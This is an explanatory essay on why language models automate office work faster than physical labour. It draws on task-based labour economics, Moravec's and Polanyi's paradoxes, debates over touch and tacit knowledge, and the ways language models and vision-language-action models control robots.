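# The limits of economic automation by language models, with physical and manual work as the test case

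## Tasks, exposure and physical work

Economic automation is the use of machines to do work that employers would otherwise pay people to do. Since about 2022, much of the discussion has centred on language models, which are AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them first on text, but today they also read images, write code and use software tools. They now do a large share of office tasks. People still do most physical work, meaning work that consists mainly of moving, handling or altering things or people, such as cutting steel, wiring a house or turning a patient in bed.

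The contrast matters for forecasts of growth and employment, and for the claim that some present or future AI system can do most economically valuable work. Researchers disagree about its cause. Some think that language models lack a kind of knowledge that text does not convey. Others think that the models already have most of this knowledge and that capable robots will soon follow. A third group thinks that cost and the layout of workplaces hold robots back more than any lack of ability. All of them use terms that labour economists developed well before language models existed.

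### Why economists study tasks

Machines usually take over particular activities rather than a whole occupation at once, and the people who did those activities spend their time on other work. Economists therefore break occupations into tasks. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as the stock of capabilities that a worker brings to it. An older measure was the average schooling of the people in an occupation, which can show that employers want more graduates but not which parts of the graduates' work computers don't do.

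The usual inventory of tasks for the United States is O*NET, a Department of Labor database of about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks. *Machinists*, a listing drawn from O*NET, gives twenty core tasks for workers who make and repair precision metal parts. Five are mostly paperwork or calculation: programming numerically controlled machine tools (tools that cut metal by following a coded list of movements), designing fixtures to hold awkward parts, working out dimensions and tolerances, studying blueprints to settle the order of operations, and recommending better procedures. Two are conversations, one with engineers and supervisors and the other with the people who write the machine programs. Twelve are plainly physical, such as clamping fixtures and cutting tools in place, marking out the metal, running the lathe or mill, checking that the work stays cool, measuring the finished part with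 a micrometer, and sorting scrap. The remaining task, diagnosing a faulty machine tool, is hard to classify because it combines reasoning that someone could do at a desk with looking, listening and touching.

(Twelve tasks in twenty does not mean sixty per cent of the day. The list carries no hours, and the share of all US working time that is physical needs an estimate of its own.)

### The 2003 scheme

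The task approach took its modern form in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which tried to explain why firms that bought computers also employed more graduates. The paper classed tasks as manual or cognitive, counting dealing with people as cognitive, and as routine or non-routine. A task is routine in this sense if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, whether or not people find it dull or easy. Driving through city traffic counted as non-routine because nobody in 2003 could write down the rules, although most adults do it without much thought.

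| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Prediction: computers replace many workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing. Prediction: computers make workers more productive. |
| Manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Prediction: computers replace many workers. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Prediction: little effect either way. |

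A machinist's work probably includes tasks in all four cells. Calculating a tolerance is routine and cognitive, designing a fixture is non-routine and cognitive, sorting scrap is close to routine manual work, and fitting new parts to a worn machine tool is among the least routine kinds of manual work.

The predictions come from a small model of production:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$$

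Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ and $L_N$ are routine and non-routine labour, $C$ is computer capital, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work. The formula adds $C$ to $L_R$, which makes computers perfect substitutes for routine workers, so the routine wage falls with the price of computing. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum, so it becomes more valuable as cheaper computing increases the sum. For each one per cent fall in the price of computers, non-routine pay rises by $1/\beta$ per cent relative to routine pay (two per cent if $\beta$ is one half). Workers move towards non-routine tasks, and computers take over the routine work they leave. Autor and colleagues applied the formula to only three of the four cells, leaving out non-routine manual work because they judged that computers neither replaced it nor helped it much.

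They then tested the model on US employment from 1960 to 1998. They used job ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor, and measured each kind of work against its 1960 distribution. Between 1970 and 1998 routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 percentile points and routine manual work by 4.3. Non-routine analytic work rose by 6.8 points, and non-routine interactive work, such as managing and directing others, by 11.5. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. The model could explain about sixty per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates. Nearly half of that effect came from changes inside occupations that kept the same name, which a count of job titles would have missed.

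The record is less informative about non-routine manual work. The measure of such work fell in every decade, and fastest in the 1960s, before computers had spread, so something else caused most of the decline. The 2003 scheme therefore offered only an expectation that computers would not affect physical jobs outside the factory.

### A forecast and its reversal

Ten years later, software could learn from examples and no longer needed a programmer to spell out every rule. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) pointed out that engineers could now automate much of city driving and reading messy handwriting, the earlier paper's two examples of non-routine tasks. They estimated which jobs could be automated on this wider view.

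For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations from their O*NET descriptions. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. Frey and Osborne also described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings that they took to mark obstacles to automation, among them finger dexterity, cramped workspaces, originality and persuasion. They then trained a statistical classifier on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data. Occupations with 47 per cent of US employment scored above 0.7, the threshold for high risk, meaning that they could potentially be automated over "perhaps a decade or two".

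The estimated risk of automation was 0.99 for telemarketers, 0.98 for bookkeeping clerks, 0.97 for cashiers and 0.79 for drivers of heavy trucks. It was 0.042 for application developers, 0.035 for lawyers and 0.009 for registered nurses. Risk fell as pay and education rose. The same pattern held within metalworking, where the risk was 0.86 for operators of computer-controlled machine tools, 0.65 for machinists and 0.36 for the people who program the tools.

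Frey and Osborne's classifier recovered labels they had held back from it quite well, scoring 0.894 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This tests how well their judgements fitted the O*NET ratings, not whether the judgements were right. Manual dexterity was supposed to be an obstacle to automation, yet it averaged 36 among the high-risk occupations and 22 among the low-risk ones. Originality averaged 32 and 51. Finger dexterity, another supposed obstacle, had been Autor and colleagues' measure of *routine* manual work. In effect, jobs ranked as safe when they called for creative and social ability, and manual skill did little to lower the risk scores of occupations at the top of the table.

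The earlier assumption that creative and social work would resist automation did not hold up. An early sign came when Michael Webb of Stanford matched the wording of 16,400 AI patents against job descriptions. Brookings, in *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, concluded from an analysis of this kind that AI would affect high-skill, high-wage occupations most, including financial managers and programmers. A 2023 study from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated exposure to language models and also ranked white-collar professionals above lower-skilled workers, according to The Bulwark's *Maybe AI Isn't Coming for Everyone's Job After All*. Clerical work stayed near the top of the exposure rankings throughout, while the professions moved above the manual trades.

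In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne revisited their own forecast that same year. They had expected creative, social and unstructured manual work to stay with people, and had ranked journalists, software engineers and architects as low risk. They now accepted that chatbots could do much of what had once required human social intelligence. They still doubted that AI would produce radical novelty, and they suspected that large language models (LLMs) might be near their ceiling, which now looks wrong. They did not change their view that physical presence limits automation, because "LLMs don't have bodies". According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, remote jobs had become more likely to be automated than in-person ones.

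### Helping, doing, doing cheaply, being used

People who cite these rankings often confuse four claims about a machine and a task. When a machinist has to program a mill, a language model *helps* if it drafts the program and the machinist corrects it. It *does the task alone* if the program is right with nobody checking. It does the task *more cheaply* if the model, the remaining supervision and the spoiled parts together cost less than the machinist's pay for the same hours. It is *in use* only if shops have adopted it. None of these claims follows from the one before, and a later one can be true when an earlier one is false, since many offices use drafting software that nobody would leave unattended.

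Most studies use "exposure" to mean that a technology could do a task or speed it up, not that it has replaced anyone. The Bulwark's article reports around a fifth of jobs with half or more of their workload "fully automated", but the OpenAI and Pennsylvania researchers had estimated where a language model could help by cutting the time a task takes.

Frey and Osborne were more careful on this point than many who quoted them. Their 47 per cent concerned technical capability, and they did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. They used cotton spinning to illustrate the role of cost. In the eighteenth century it was at first mechanised only in Britain, because British wages were so high relative to the price of equipment. As an example of resistance to adoption, they noted that the British government scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records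 in 2011 after doctors resisted it.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) builds some of these distinctions into its measurements. A language model classified 18,797 O*NET tasks in each of 124 countries by whether current technology could take over a meaningful share of the labour under local conditions and, separately, whether that would replace workers, assist them or do either. The exposed share of tasks runs from 3.3 per cent in South Sudan to 61.6 per cent in China. Replacing American conditions with local ones changes 43.2 per cent of all classifications from exposed to unexposed in low-income economies, compared with 6.7 per cent in high-income economies.

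A language model's labels are judgements, so Garg and colleagues compared them with what firms and users do. In 19 of 23 European comparisons, the country-specific scores predicted firms' reported AI use better than fixed scores and readiness measures alone. The link to Claude use was much weaker. A broad work activity takes up more of a country's Claude use where its local score is higher (a standardised association of 0.19), but for single tasks the association is close to zero (about 0.02), so a high exposure score for one task is a weak guide to whether anyone in a given country is using AI for it.

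Counting the tasks a machine can do may also understate automation's effect on a job. In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters. Nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts, so a task-by-task assessment would have rated the job safe. It disappeared anyway because street lighting changed so that nobody needed to climb. Autor and colleagues had earlier made a similar point about cash machines, which took over much of a bank teller's work though they could not check a signature or make conversation.

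### What comes out of a language model

A language model takes in text, and now images, and produces text a short piece at a time. Its output may be prose for a person to read, code for a computer to run, or a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a program and the inputs to give it. Software around the model carries out the request, for example by searching a database, sending an order or changing a file. This is enough to finish a task that takes place entirely on a computer.

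A language model can do part of the work in a machine shop. It can write a cutting program, which is a list of positions, speeds and tool changes, and send it to the mill through a tool call. The mill will cut whatever is in its vice, so a person or a robot has to clamp the right steel bar there, square and tight, put a sharp cutter in the spindle, and notice if the bar begins to shake. A person might do this by following the model's instructions on a screen. A robot needs its own controller, called a robot policy, which is a program, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and the positions of the robot's joints into its next movement, many times over before the part is finished.

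## The view that manual skill cannot be learned from text

People who hold this view accept that a language model can help in a machine shop. They doubt that it can learn the work around the cutting program, such as clamping the bar, hearing that a cutter has gone dull, or choosing an order of operations that does not leave the last hole hidden under the clamp. Machinists learn these things by doing them next to someone who already can. Hardly any of this knowledge gets into the text that language models learn from, so a bigger model trained on more of the same text would not learn it either.

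Part of the case rests on two distinct older ideas that writers on automation often mention together. Moravec's paradox is about which skills are hard to build into a machine, and Polanyi's paradox is about what people can put into words.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that in an absolute sense "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". In the early 1970s, he wrote, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often they failed altogether. By 1991 two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody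 typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

His explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. We don't notice these abilities because all other people and most animals have them too. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and we are not very good at it, but we had no competition until computers arrived. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) gives the example of a clerk who has to shut out the noise down the hall and the feel of the chair to add up a column of figures. Most of the clerk's effort goes into suppressing what the brain does well, which a calculator doesn't have to do.

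He also estimated the size of the difference. He compared circuits in the retina with computer-vision programs that detect the same edges and movements, and estimated that matching a whole brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second (a hundred trillion in the later essay). By that estimate, an average computer in 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

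Moravec thought the gap would close. In 1991 he expected robots to be cleaning bathrooms, cooking meals from fresh ingredients and tuning up cars by about 2010, and to have most human abilities by 2040. People who cite his paradox as a reason why plumbers' jobs are safe leave out this prediction. His dates have not held up so far. A single data-centre chip now exceeds both of his estimates of the brain's computing power, yet no robot routinely cooks dinner for strangers in their own kitchens, so a lack of computing power can't have been the only obstacle.

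Moravec also overestimated how hard language would be for machines. *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces a 1997 passage in which he describes human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction together on the mountain tops. Conversation has since turned out to be far easier for machines than hand-eye coordination. In 2000 he doubted that reasoning programs would acquire broad verbal common sense in the coming decades. He was probably right about the programs he had in mind, such as Cyc, whose builders entered facts about everyday life by hand. But he did not consider learning from text, which is how language models picked up a great deal of verbal common sense.

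### What nobody writes down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but hardly anyone can explain how. David Autor, an economist who helped develop the 2003 task scheme, named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014 because it accounts for the scheme's non-routine half.

Machine learning weakens the point considerably because it needs no stated rules. Few native speakers of English can explain when to use "the", yet language models use it correctly because the web holds billions of sentences in which people have done so. A skill is therefore out of a language model's reach only if people can't describe it and it also leaves no usable record. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also machined prototype rocket-engine parts, examines whether manual work is like that in *Frontier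 AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025). He wrote it after a series of models had failed to plan how to machine one simple brass part, and his explanation for the failure has four steps.

It begins with the fact that machinists rarely write down what they know. They aren't guarding secrets; it is just quicker to show an apprentice than to document every consideration behind a setup. Karvonen gives a good example. A long, thin brass rod bends away from the cutting tool, and the textbook remedy is to support its far end, but the pressure of the support can make soft brass bow like a stiff noodle of spaghetti. What mentors teach instead is to start with a bar several times too thick and cut it to its final diameter in a single deep pass, so that the metal not yet cut holds the rod steady. This goes against the usual advice to take several light cuts. (The trick is now on the web,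 in Karvonen's essay, and a model trained on it may well repeat it. Each item of this kind can be put into words. The trouble is that there are so many, and that a machinist who has absorbed them has no reason to sit down and type them out.)

Programmers and lawyers don't record all their reasoning either, but their work leaves code, revision histories and contracts, which are detailed and already digital. A machine shop produces a metal part, and the corresponding detail is in the forces between the tool, the metal and the clamp during the cut, which are very hard to digitise. This seems to be the strongest of the four steps, because it explains why unspoken skill was no obstacle in language or programming but might be one in machining.

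Karvonen also argues that manual work is harder to score than code. Models became good at programming partly through reinforcement learning, in which software scores each attempt and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Code suits this because a computer can run it and check the result. A badly made part may only raise the failure rate slightly some years later, and badly applied waterproofing shows up as rot long after the builder has gone. That is true, but the difficulty of scoring doesn't separate manual work from office work very cleanly. A micrometer tells a machinist within seconds whether a diameter is right, whereas a careless clause in a contract may go unnoticed until there is a lawsuit. Difficulty of scoring would explain slow progress in waterproofing much better than slow progress in turning metal.

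The last step in the argument is that physical practice is expensive. A failed program wastes some computing time, but Karvonen did thousands of dollars' worth of damage in his early years in manufacturing and lost tens of thousands more in revenue because he worked slowly while he learned. A single bad mistake can cost hundreds of thousands, and mistakes with heavy machinery or on a building site can injure or kill people. However, although every human apprentice has to go through the expensive years in person, a company that has trained one robot policy can copy it to every robot of the same design. The cost of practice therefore matters less for later machines than for the first.

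Karvonen concluded that there would probably be a period, of unknown length, in which AI automates much remote work but few skilled physical jobs. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had predicted that nearly all jobs would disappear at about the same time.

### Touch

One reply is that AI no longer has to learn from text. If machinists won't write down what they know, someone can film them. In 2025 the robot makers Figure and Tesla both planned to train humanoid robots largely on video of people using their hands. Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), argued that this would fail because video doesn't capture most of what matters. Brooks has built robots for decades, at MIT and at several companies. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because he sells wheeled warehouse robots to customers who might otherwise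 wait for humanoids.

Brooks starts from the successes that make robot makers confident. Neural networks learned from huge collections of examples to transcribe speech, label images and write. He argues that this worked because engineers already knew how to turn each kind of signal into data that kept what mattered. The telephone industry had spent much of the twentieth century working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Photography and television had done something similar for sight, and writing had done it for language thousands of years earlier. Nothing comparable exists for touch, which nobody knows how to record in full, store, send or play back.

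Brooks illustrates what is missing with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, she does the same with anaesthetised fingertips. She can see and still has feeling in the rest of her hand, but she fumbles one match after another and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip, so people can tighten their grip before they drop it.

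Most robot training captures little of this. Besides video, the usual method is for a person to steer a robot's arms repeatedly by remote control while software records the movements. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, on its defects: the operator gets no feeling of force at the wrists and no sense of touch, can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them, and works to a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. Holson adds that this is good enough for folding towels. It is not good enough for a machinist's work, since a machinist can feel a thousandth-of-an-inch ridge with a fingertip that would be invisible on film.

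The films show that touch matters a great deal to someone who has relied on it all her life, but they don't show that a machine needs it in the same form. Even with numb fingers, the woman did light the match. Engineers can also give a robot things that people lack, such as a camera in the palm of the hand. Brooks's claim that learning succeeds only when someone has first worked out how to record the signal is a reasonable guess, but it generalises from three cases. If it is right, the remedy is an engineering project to build good touch sensors and collect data with them. Researchers at MIT have begun this work. In one project from 2025, the operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, so that the robot's touch sensors record what happens while the person feels some of the resistance in the joints. Brooks approves of this work but thinks it is at an early stage, and he expects the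 first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

### Scoring occupations by the theory

If these ideas are right, we should be able to use them to predict which occupations are hard to automate, whatever current models can do. Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics tried to do this in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). He had three AI models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) rate more than 19,000 O*NET tasks on four factors, each from 0 (hardest to automate) to 2 (easiest). The examples in the table come from his instructions to the models.

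| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance variance | Trained workers all do it about equally well, which Schaal takes as a sign that evolution has perfected the skill. Example: drawing blood. | Some do it far better than others. Example: devising trading algorithms. |
| Data abundance | Hardly any digital examples exist. Example: adjusting machinery by feel and sound. | Examples are plentiful. Example: debugging code. |
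| Tacit knowledge | It takes years of experience. Example: inspecting a venue for an event. | A beginner can do it. Example: typing paper forms into a spreadsheet. |
| Algorithmic gap | The human brain has a large advantage. Example: repairing plumbing. | The brain has little advantage. Example: writing software documentation. |

An occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks:

$$E_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}(PV_i + DA_i + TK_i + AG_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

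Here $E_j$ is the exposure of occupation $j$, the four terms in brackets are the scores of task $i$ in the same order as in the table, and the weight $w_i$ is twice as large for tasks that O*NET classifies as core to the job.

The five most exposed occupations were online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers, market research analysts and pharmacy technicians. The three models' ratings varied more for pharmacy technicians than for any other occupation, and Schaal suspects an error. The least exposed were riggers (who move heavy loads with cables and hoists), power-line installers and repairers, quarry rock splitters, repairers of furnace linings, and labourers on oil and gas fields. Among broad groups of jobs, management, science and engineering had the highest scores, and maintenance, farming and construction the lowest. Exposure rose with pay. The index agreed quite well with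 the 2023 ratings from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania (a correlation of 0.72) and correlated negatively with Frey and Osborne's older forecast.

Much of this ranking came from the instructions, which required the models to give 0 for the algorithmic gap to any task with significant physical handling. If repairing a pipe and writing a manual both score 1 on the other three factors, the repair ends up at 0.75 and the manual at 1.25. That is a difference of half a point on a two-point scale before anyone has considered whether a machine could do either task. The instructions on data abundance push the scores in the same direction, so riggers were bound to rank near the bottom. The 0.72 correlation with the earlier study offers little reassurance, because that study also relied on judgements about what software could do, made partly by a language model.

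Schaal's scoring treats tacit knowledge as seniority, which is narrower than Polanyi's idea. The most informative result, which the instructions did not obviously determine, is that well-paid occupations scored highest on this measure. The measure was also negatively related to the other three factors, so the jobs most protected by experience tended to be the least protected by the others. Scored this way, Polanyi's paradox protects the senior manager better than the farm labourer. That fits Karvonen's case badly unless one adds, as he does, that the manager's know-how leaves a trail of documents.

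### Narayanan's critique

Arvind Narayanan rejected this whole line of thought in an essay published by AI as Normal Technology. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), where he is a faculty associate, introduced the essay in a notice titled *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Narayanan begins by pointing out that nobody had tested the paradox. Testing it would mean taking a sample of tasks, measuring how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plotting one measure against the other. If the paradox were true, the points would slope downwards.

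The result would depend on which tasks were sampled. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or picking next year's hit songs. Researchers find neither kind very interesting. They work on things that people do easily and machines do badly, like playing football, because they know that success is possible, and on things that machines do easily and people find useful, like web search. Narayanan argues that anyone who looks only at those two groups will find that the tasks easier for people are harder for machines, whether or not this is true of tasks in general, so the paradox mostly reflects which problems AI researchers choose to study.

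Narayanan makes two further objections to Moravec's paradox. One is that reasoning was never as easy for machines as Moravec supposed, because the programs he admired worked only in closed worlds with complete rules, like chess or stacking blocks, and broke down on real problems. The other is that the paradox is a poor basis for prediction. Computer vision used to be a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines, until deep learning transformed it in about 2012. Most of the ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, but researchers had lacked fast graphics chips. Something similar could happen in robotics at any time, so Narayanan regards the paradox as false comfort for anyone who hopes that manual jobs are safe.

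Several studies from 2026 come close to the test he describes, though none tests machines on physical tasks. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) covers 100 puzzles of several types, including arithmetic, mazes, sudoku and Minesweeper. It measures difficulty for people by the time they took, and difficulty for models by the length of their written reasoning. Within each type, people and models mostly had trouble with the same puzzles. Across all the types together, puzzles that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. Arithmetic was the hardest type for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people. The maze result fits Moravec's view. But the negative relationship comes from including both arithmetic and mazes, and a different choice of puzzles could have removed it,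 which is the problem Narayanan raised.

On longer computer tasks, what was hard for people was generally hard for AI agents too, the opposite of the slogan. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorts such tasks by how long a person would need. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3 per cent were hard for the agents, compared with 57.4 per cent of tasks of between half an hour and two hours and 44.4 per cent of shorter ones. The exception was that only 11.1 per cent of the shortest tasks were easy for the agents, because many of them depended on seeing the screen accurately and interacting with it. *CogToM* (2026), a set of questions about what other people think, feel and perceive, has a similar exception. Models generally did best where human experts agreed on the answer, but on the questions about perception the experts agreed every time and the models got fewer than 30 per cent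 right.

Tasks that are hard for people are mostly hard for machines too, contrary to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. But perception is repeatedly among the exceptions, as Moravec predicted.

Narayanan's argument about selection is also weaker when applied to a list of jobs than to a list of research problems, because O*NET records what employers pay people to do, regardless of what AI researchers find interesting. But a list of jobs has its own bias, because a manual task drops out of people's jobs once a machine can do it cheaply, as hand spinning did in the eighteenth century. The remaining manual work has survived two centuries of attempts to mechanise it, while language models have been used for office work for only a few years. Some of the apparent resistance of manual jobs to automation may therefore come from this history rather than from evolution.

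His example of computer vision is much stronger evidence against the evolutionary explanation than against Karvonen or Brooks. Sight is as old as movement, so if evolutionary age made a skill hard to automate, vision should have been as hard as dexterity. Vision was automated first, and the obvious difference is that the world was full of digital photographs and had no recordings of touch.

### What could shorten the wait

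Missing data and slow feedback are obstacles that can be removed, and Karvonen suggested two ways this might happen sooner than he expected. One was that AI systems might take over AI research and then find methods that learn from far fewer examples. AI is much closer to taking over than when he wrote, since it now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of the research there. But it is still a guess that a better algorithm is what is missing. If Brooks is right that nobody is yet recording the relevant signal, a better algorithm would not be enough without sensors to record it.

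His other suggestion was simulation, which would allow practice without breaking machines and scoring without a wait of several years. This is already within reach for cutting metal on computer-controlled machine tools, because the software machinists use to prepare their programs can accurately simulate most operations. Many other manufacturing processes have no good simulator, and even a good one differs from a real shop in ways that a robot would discover only on the job. On this reasoning, machining should be automated earlier than most skilled manual work, even though Karvonen drew his argument from that trade.

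## The view that general AI models will soon operate machines

Many people already do manual work by controlling machines from a distance. Surgeons operate from a console across the operating theatre, pilots on ships service oil wells with the arms of underwater vehicles, and robotics companies pay operators to fold towels with a pair of robot arms so that software can learn from the recordings. Because they all work by looking at screens and moving controls, their jobs are remote work, meaning work that a person can do entirely through a computer, even though the results are physical.

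The case for rapid physical automation starts from the claim that an AI system that could do all remote work could also operate remote-controlled machines. It could then do any manual job for which somebody builds such a machine. On this view, a shortage of machines may delay automation, but AI would not need a separate kind of intelligence for manual work.

### What remote control proves

The argument is about a future system, because no present model can do all remote work. The ambiguity of "all remote work" also weakens it. If the phrase includes driving robots, the conclusion is true by definition. If it means desk work, the conclusion holds only if desk work requires the same abilities as operating a machine. There is a decent case that it largely does. An adult who has never driven an excavator can move earth with one after some hours and do it well after some months, because they already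 understand space, weight, and cause and effect. A system that could do every desk job would also have to learn habits that nobody in the office has written down, so it would already be able to pick up tacit knowledge. However, the models that Karvonen tested in 2025 were already good programmers when they failed to plan how to make one brass part. Their ability at desk work had not carried over, and whether it does in newer models would have to be tested.

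Remote control also bears on Brooks's point about touch, because it shows that skilled manual work is possible without touch, at least with a machine built for the job. For most of their history, surgical robots gave the surgeon no sense of force, and surgeons learned to judge how hard they were pulling from how the tissue stretched on the screen. But remote control is too clumsy for much of a machinist's work, so the argument covers only the jobs that people can do at a distance. Touch sensors could extend that range. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, used readings from such sensors to correct its movements, though the benefit depended on how the researchers presented the readings.

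Remote control is a good test of hardware because it separates a robot's body from its software. If an operator can load a dishwasher with a robot, its motors and grippers are good enough for that job. Robot bodies are better than one might expect. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe how the company Physical Intelligence had robots fold shirts, make espresso and peel vegetables, all using simple grippers with two parallel fingers. One pair of industrial arms folded T-shirts successfully 80 per cent of the time, although the training data contained no folding by that robot. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company says its software did about as well at this task as experienced operators controlling the same arms for the first time.

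Delay is the hardest problem for this view. Berman, Ilie and colleagues estimated in *Claude plays robotics* (2026), a study published by Claude's maker, Anthropic, that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 decisions a second. A language model that answers without reasoning first manages 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Reasoning adds to the delay. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the robotics company Galbot needed 250 replies from the model, averaging about 40 seconds each, for a 30-second run of locomotion. The team had to pause the simulation while the model spent nearly three hours reasoning. Delay matters less for a fixed arm at a bench, since a cup stays on the table however long the model takes, but anything that can fall, spill or roll away needs a faster controller.

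### A robot as one more tool

One way to get that speed is for the language model to start a faster system. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), an essay from MIT, compares a robot with the calculators, search engines and whole computers that language models already operate through tool calls. Researchers had long accepted that a language model might plan a robot's work in outline, but they doubted that it could take full control, because it was too slow, had a poor sense of space and understood too little about physical cause and effect. Isola thinks that models such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra are weakening all three objections.

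Berman and colleagues tried four ways of connecting the two, and they differ mainly in what keeps the robot moving between the model's replies.

| What the language model produces | What moves the robot between replies | Effect of slow replies |
|---|---|---|
| Forces or small movements, one reply at a time | Nothing | A standing robot falls over; a fixed arm waits |
| A control program | The program, at computer speed | Small, if the program is right |
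| Orders to a ready-made robot policy, such as a direction to walk in | The policy | Small |
| A training set-up in which a new policy learns by trial and error | The new policy | Small afterwards, but training takes hours |

The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, and did much better when they supervised a ready-made policy.

Language models are well suited to operating machines by writing programs, because programming is what they do best. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) had Anthropic employees who were not roboticists get a robot dog to perform various tasks. The team with Claude's help got more done, and faster, than the team with only the internet. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) reports that the model, while learning to press a lift button with a robot, wrote an unprompted short program that used the camera picture to correct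 the arm. Researchers can save and reuse a program like that, so the model has to do the slow reasoning only once.

Isola argues that such abilities could spread quickly. Engineers now fit each type of robot with its own software, usually running on board, so every new type means more work. A language model runs in a data centre and isn't tuned to any particular machine. A manufacturer would only have to let it read the sensors and send commands to the motors, and each improvement in the model would then reach cars and factory arms at once, with no new hardware. Isola concedes that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems, that slow replies and unreliability matter most where mistakes are dangerous, and that hackers could use the same connection.

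The essay does not discuss the cost of this approach. The best results tend to come when the language model checks the movements a policy proposes before the robot makes them, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) calls this arrangement costly but effective. It also requires that someone has already made a policy worth supervising.

### How a vision-language-action model moves an arm

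Robots that do manual work usually run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Ai and colleagues describe a model that goes through the following cycle.

1. It receives images from up to four cameras (one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one facing back), along with some frames from the last few seconds, the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen".
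2. A separate model picks the next small step, such as opening the fridge door. An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look when the step is done, since a phrase like "open the fridge" leaves out how to take hold of the handle.
3. A vision-language model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) processes all of this. It had learned from web images and text what fridges and handles look like before it had anything to do with robots.
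4. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the vision-language model's internal state and puts out a run of 50 commands. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, this is one second of movement.
5. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands and then starts again from fresh images. The network works out the next run while the arm is still finishing the last one. The developers also simulate delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training, so the arm does not stop and start.

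A vision-language-action (VLA) model deals with delay by generating movements in short sequences, so its large network has to produce output only two or three times a second.

The action expert can't simply output the average of what people did in the training data. Some demonstrators pick up a mug by the handle and others by the rim, and a hand aimed halfway between the two may close on nothing. Most recent VLAs use a method called flow matching instead. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, set it out compactly. Take a demonstrated run of movements $X$ and a run of random numbers $\epsilon$, and mix them:

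$$X_{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau X$$

As $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from pure noise to the demonstration. During training, the network receives the mixture, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict $X - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the movement. After training there is no demonstration, so the network starts from fresh noise and takes a few steps (four in *ScaleVLA*, five in π0.7), each in the direction it predicts. Depending on the noise, the resulting movement can go to the handle or the rim, but it rarely goes to the gap between them.

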